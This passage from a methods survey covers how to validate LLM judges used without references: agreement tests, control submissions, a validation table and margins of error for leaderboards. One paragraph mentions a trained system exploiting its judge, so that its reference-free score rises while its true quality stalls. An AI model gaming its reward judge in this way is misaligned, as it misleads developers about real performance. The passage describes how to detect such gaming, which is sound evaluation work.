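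*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for the same people to score every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of human scores for each item, replaces one with the LLM's score, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than an acceptable amount. About 100 items are often enough. LLMs passed in about half the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

When either test is applied to reference-free judging, the human annotators should see the reference and the LLM should not. The result shows whether the LLM could replace one of the people who graded with a reference. It is only weak evidence that the LLM treats all systems alike, since an LLM can pass overall while consistently overrating one system. Both tests also use the other annotators as the standard, so neither can detect an error that the annotators share.

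### Control submissions

Some failures are easy to detect with outputs whose correct score is obvious. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses such controls in a benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. A model writes a full legal opinion on each case, and three LLM judges score it against a reference solution averaging about 7,000 words. The benchmark reports the median score.

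Zubaer and colleagues also submitted three kinds of control as if a model had written them. The reference solutions scored 100, while solutions to a different case and texts that only repeated the facts of the case scored 0. The solutions to a different case are well written and full of plausible legal argument, so their score of 0 shows that the judges do not reward legal style alone.

A judge with the reference can pass these controls easily by checking which text matches it, so the controls reveal more when the reference is hidden. If a reference-free judge gives a wrong-case solution a good score, it is not checking the solution closely against the task. Scoring the reference itself as an answer shows where the top of the scale lies. Seo and colleagues in effect ran this control when they scored the original authors' own repositories.

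Obvious controls test only the ends of the scale. GPBam's 32 models scored between 5 and 76, and a judge can place the extremes correctly while making mistakes in between. To test the middle of the scale, a researcher can damage a reference by changing one number, deleting a component or replacing a working function with a placeholder, and then check how far the reference-free score falls. Because the researcher chose the damage, the researcher knows without further grading that the score should fall.

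### A validation procedure

The evidence to collect depends on which of the four meanings of "stand in" the researcher intends:

| Use | Outputs that need references | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ranking systems | The same random tasks for every system | Average gap for each system, corrected averages, and intervals for the differences |
| (b) Ranking outputs for the same task | Several outputs per task, similar in quality | Correlation within tasks, share of ties, and share of pairs in the right order |
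| (c) Reporting a level | A random sample of each system's outputs | Corrected average or pass rate, with rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs |
| (d) Selecting outputs or training | Full sets of candidates, and outputs from the trained system | Share of the possible gain captured, and the reference-based score as selection or training proceeds |

Whatever the judge will be used for, the researcher should first test it on control submissions, because this takes almost no work and a judge that fails needs no further study. The researcher should then settle on the judge, its prompt, the number of runs and the acceptable error before looking at the referenced sample.

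For a leaderboard, it matters most whether the gap between the two scores differs from system to system, because a constant gap leaves the order unchanged. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across questions and each system is checked against 100 references, the difference between two systems' gaps has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, assuming independent errors. A reference-free lead smaller than that would be weak evidence that one system is better. The check is practical because one set of references can serve every system. At the hour per question that Krumdick and colleagues needed, 100 references take about 100 hours of expert time.

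An average correction is not enough when scores are used to pass or fail answers, because errors near the pass mark can change the verdict. Zhu recommends reporting the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each checklist item, with confidence intervals that account for having several answers to the same question. Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist totals correlated at 0.92 with the true totals, but with a pass mark of six items out of ten, one verdict in ten was wrong.

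If the judge is used to select among candidates, every candidate in a set has to be checked against a reference, including those the judge rejected, to find any good ones it missed. The candidates should come from the system that will be deployed and be about as numerous as in deployment. If the judge is used in training, the references have to stay out of the reward. The system has started to exploit the judge if its reference-free score keeps rising while its reference-based score on held-out tasks levels off or falls.

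A validation result can go out of date, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 labels for each new system or period. The gap can change with a new version of the judge model, an edited prompt, a different mix of tasks, or a system built in a new way. It can also change when developers have spent months improving their system against the same judge. Repeating the control submissions every time, and the referenced sample after any of these changes, would catch most such failures. When a reference-free score improves sharply and nobody has checked the gap since, the new system's outputs should be the first to get references.
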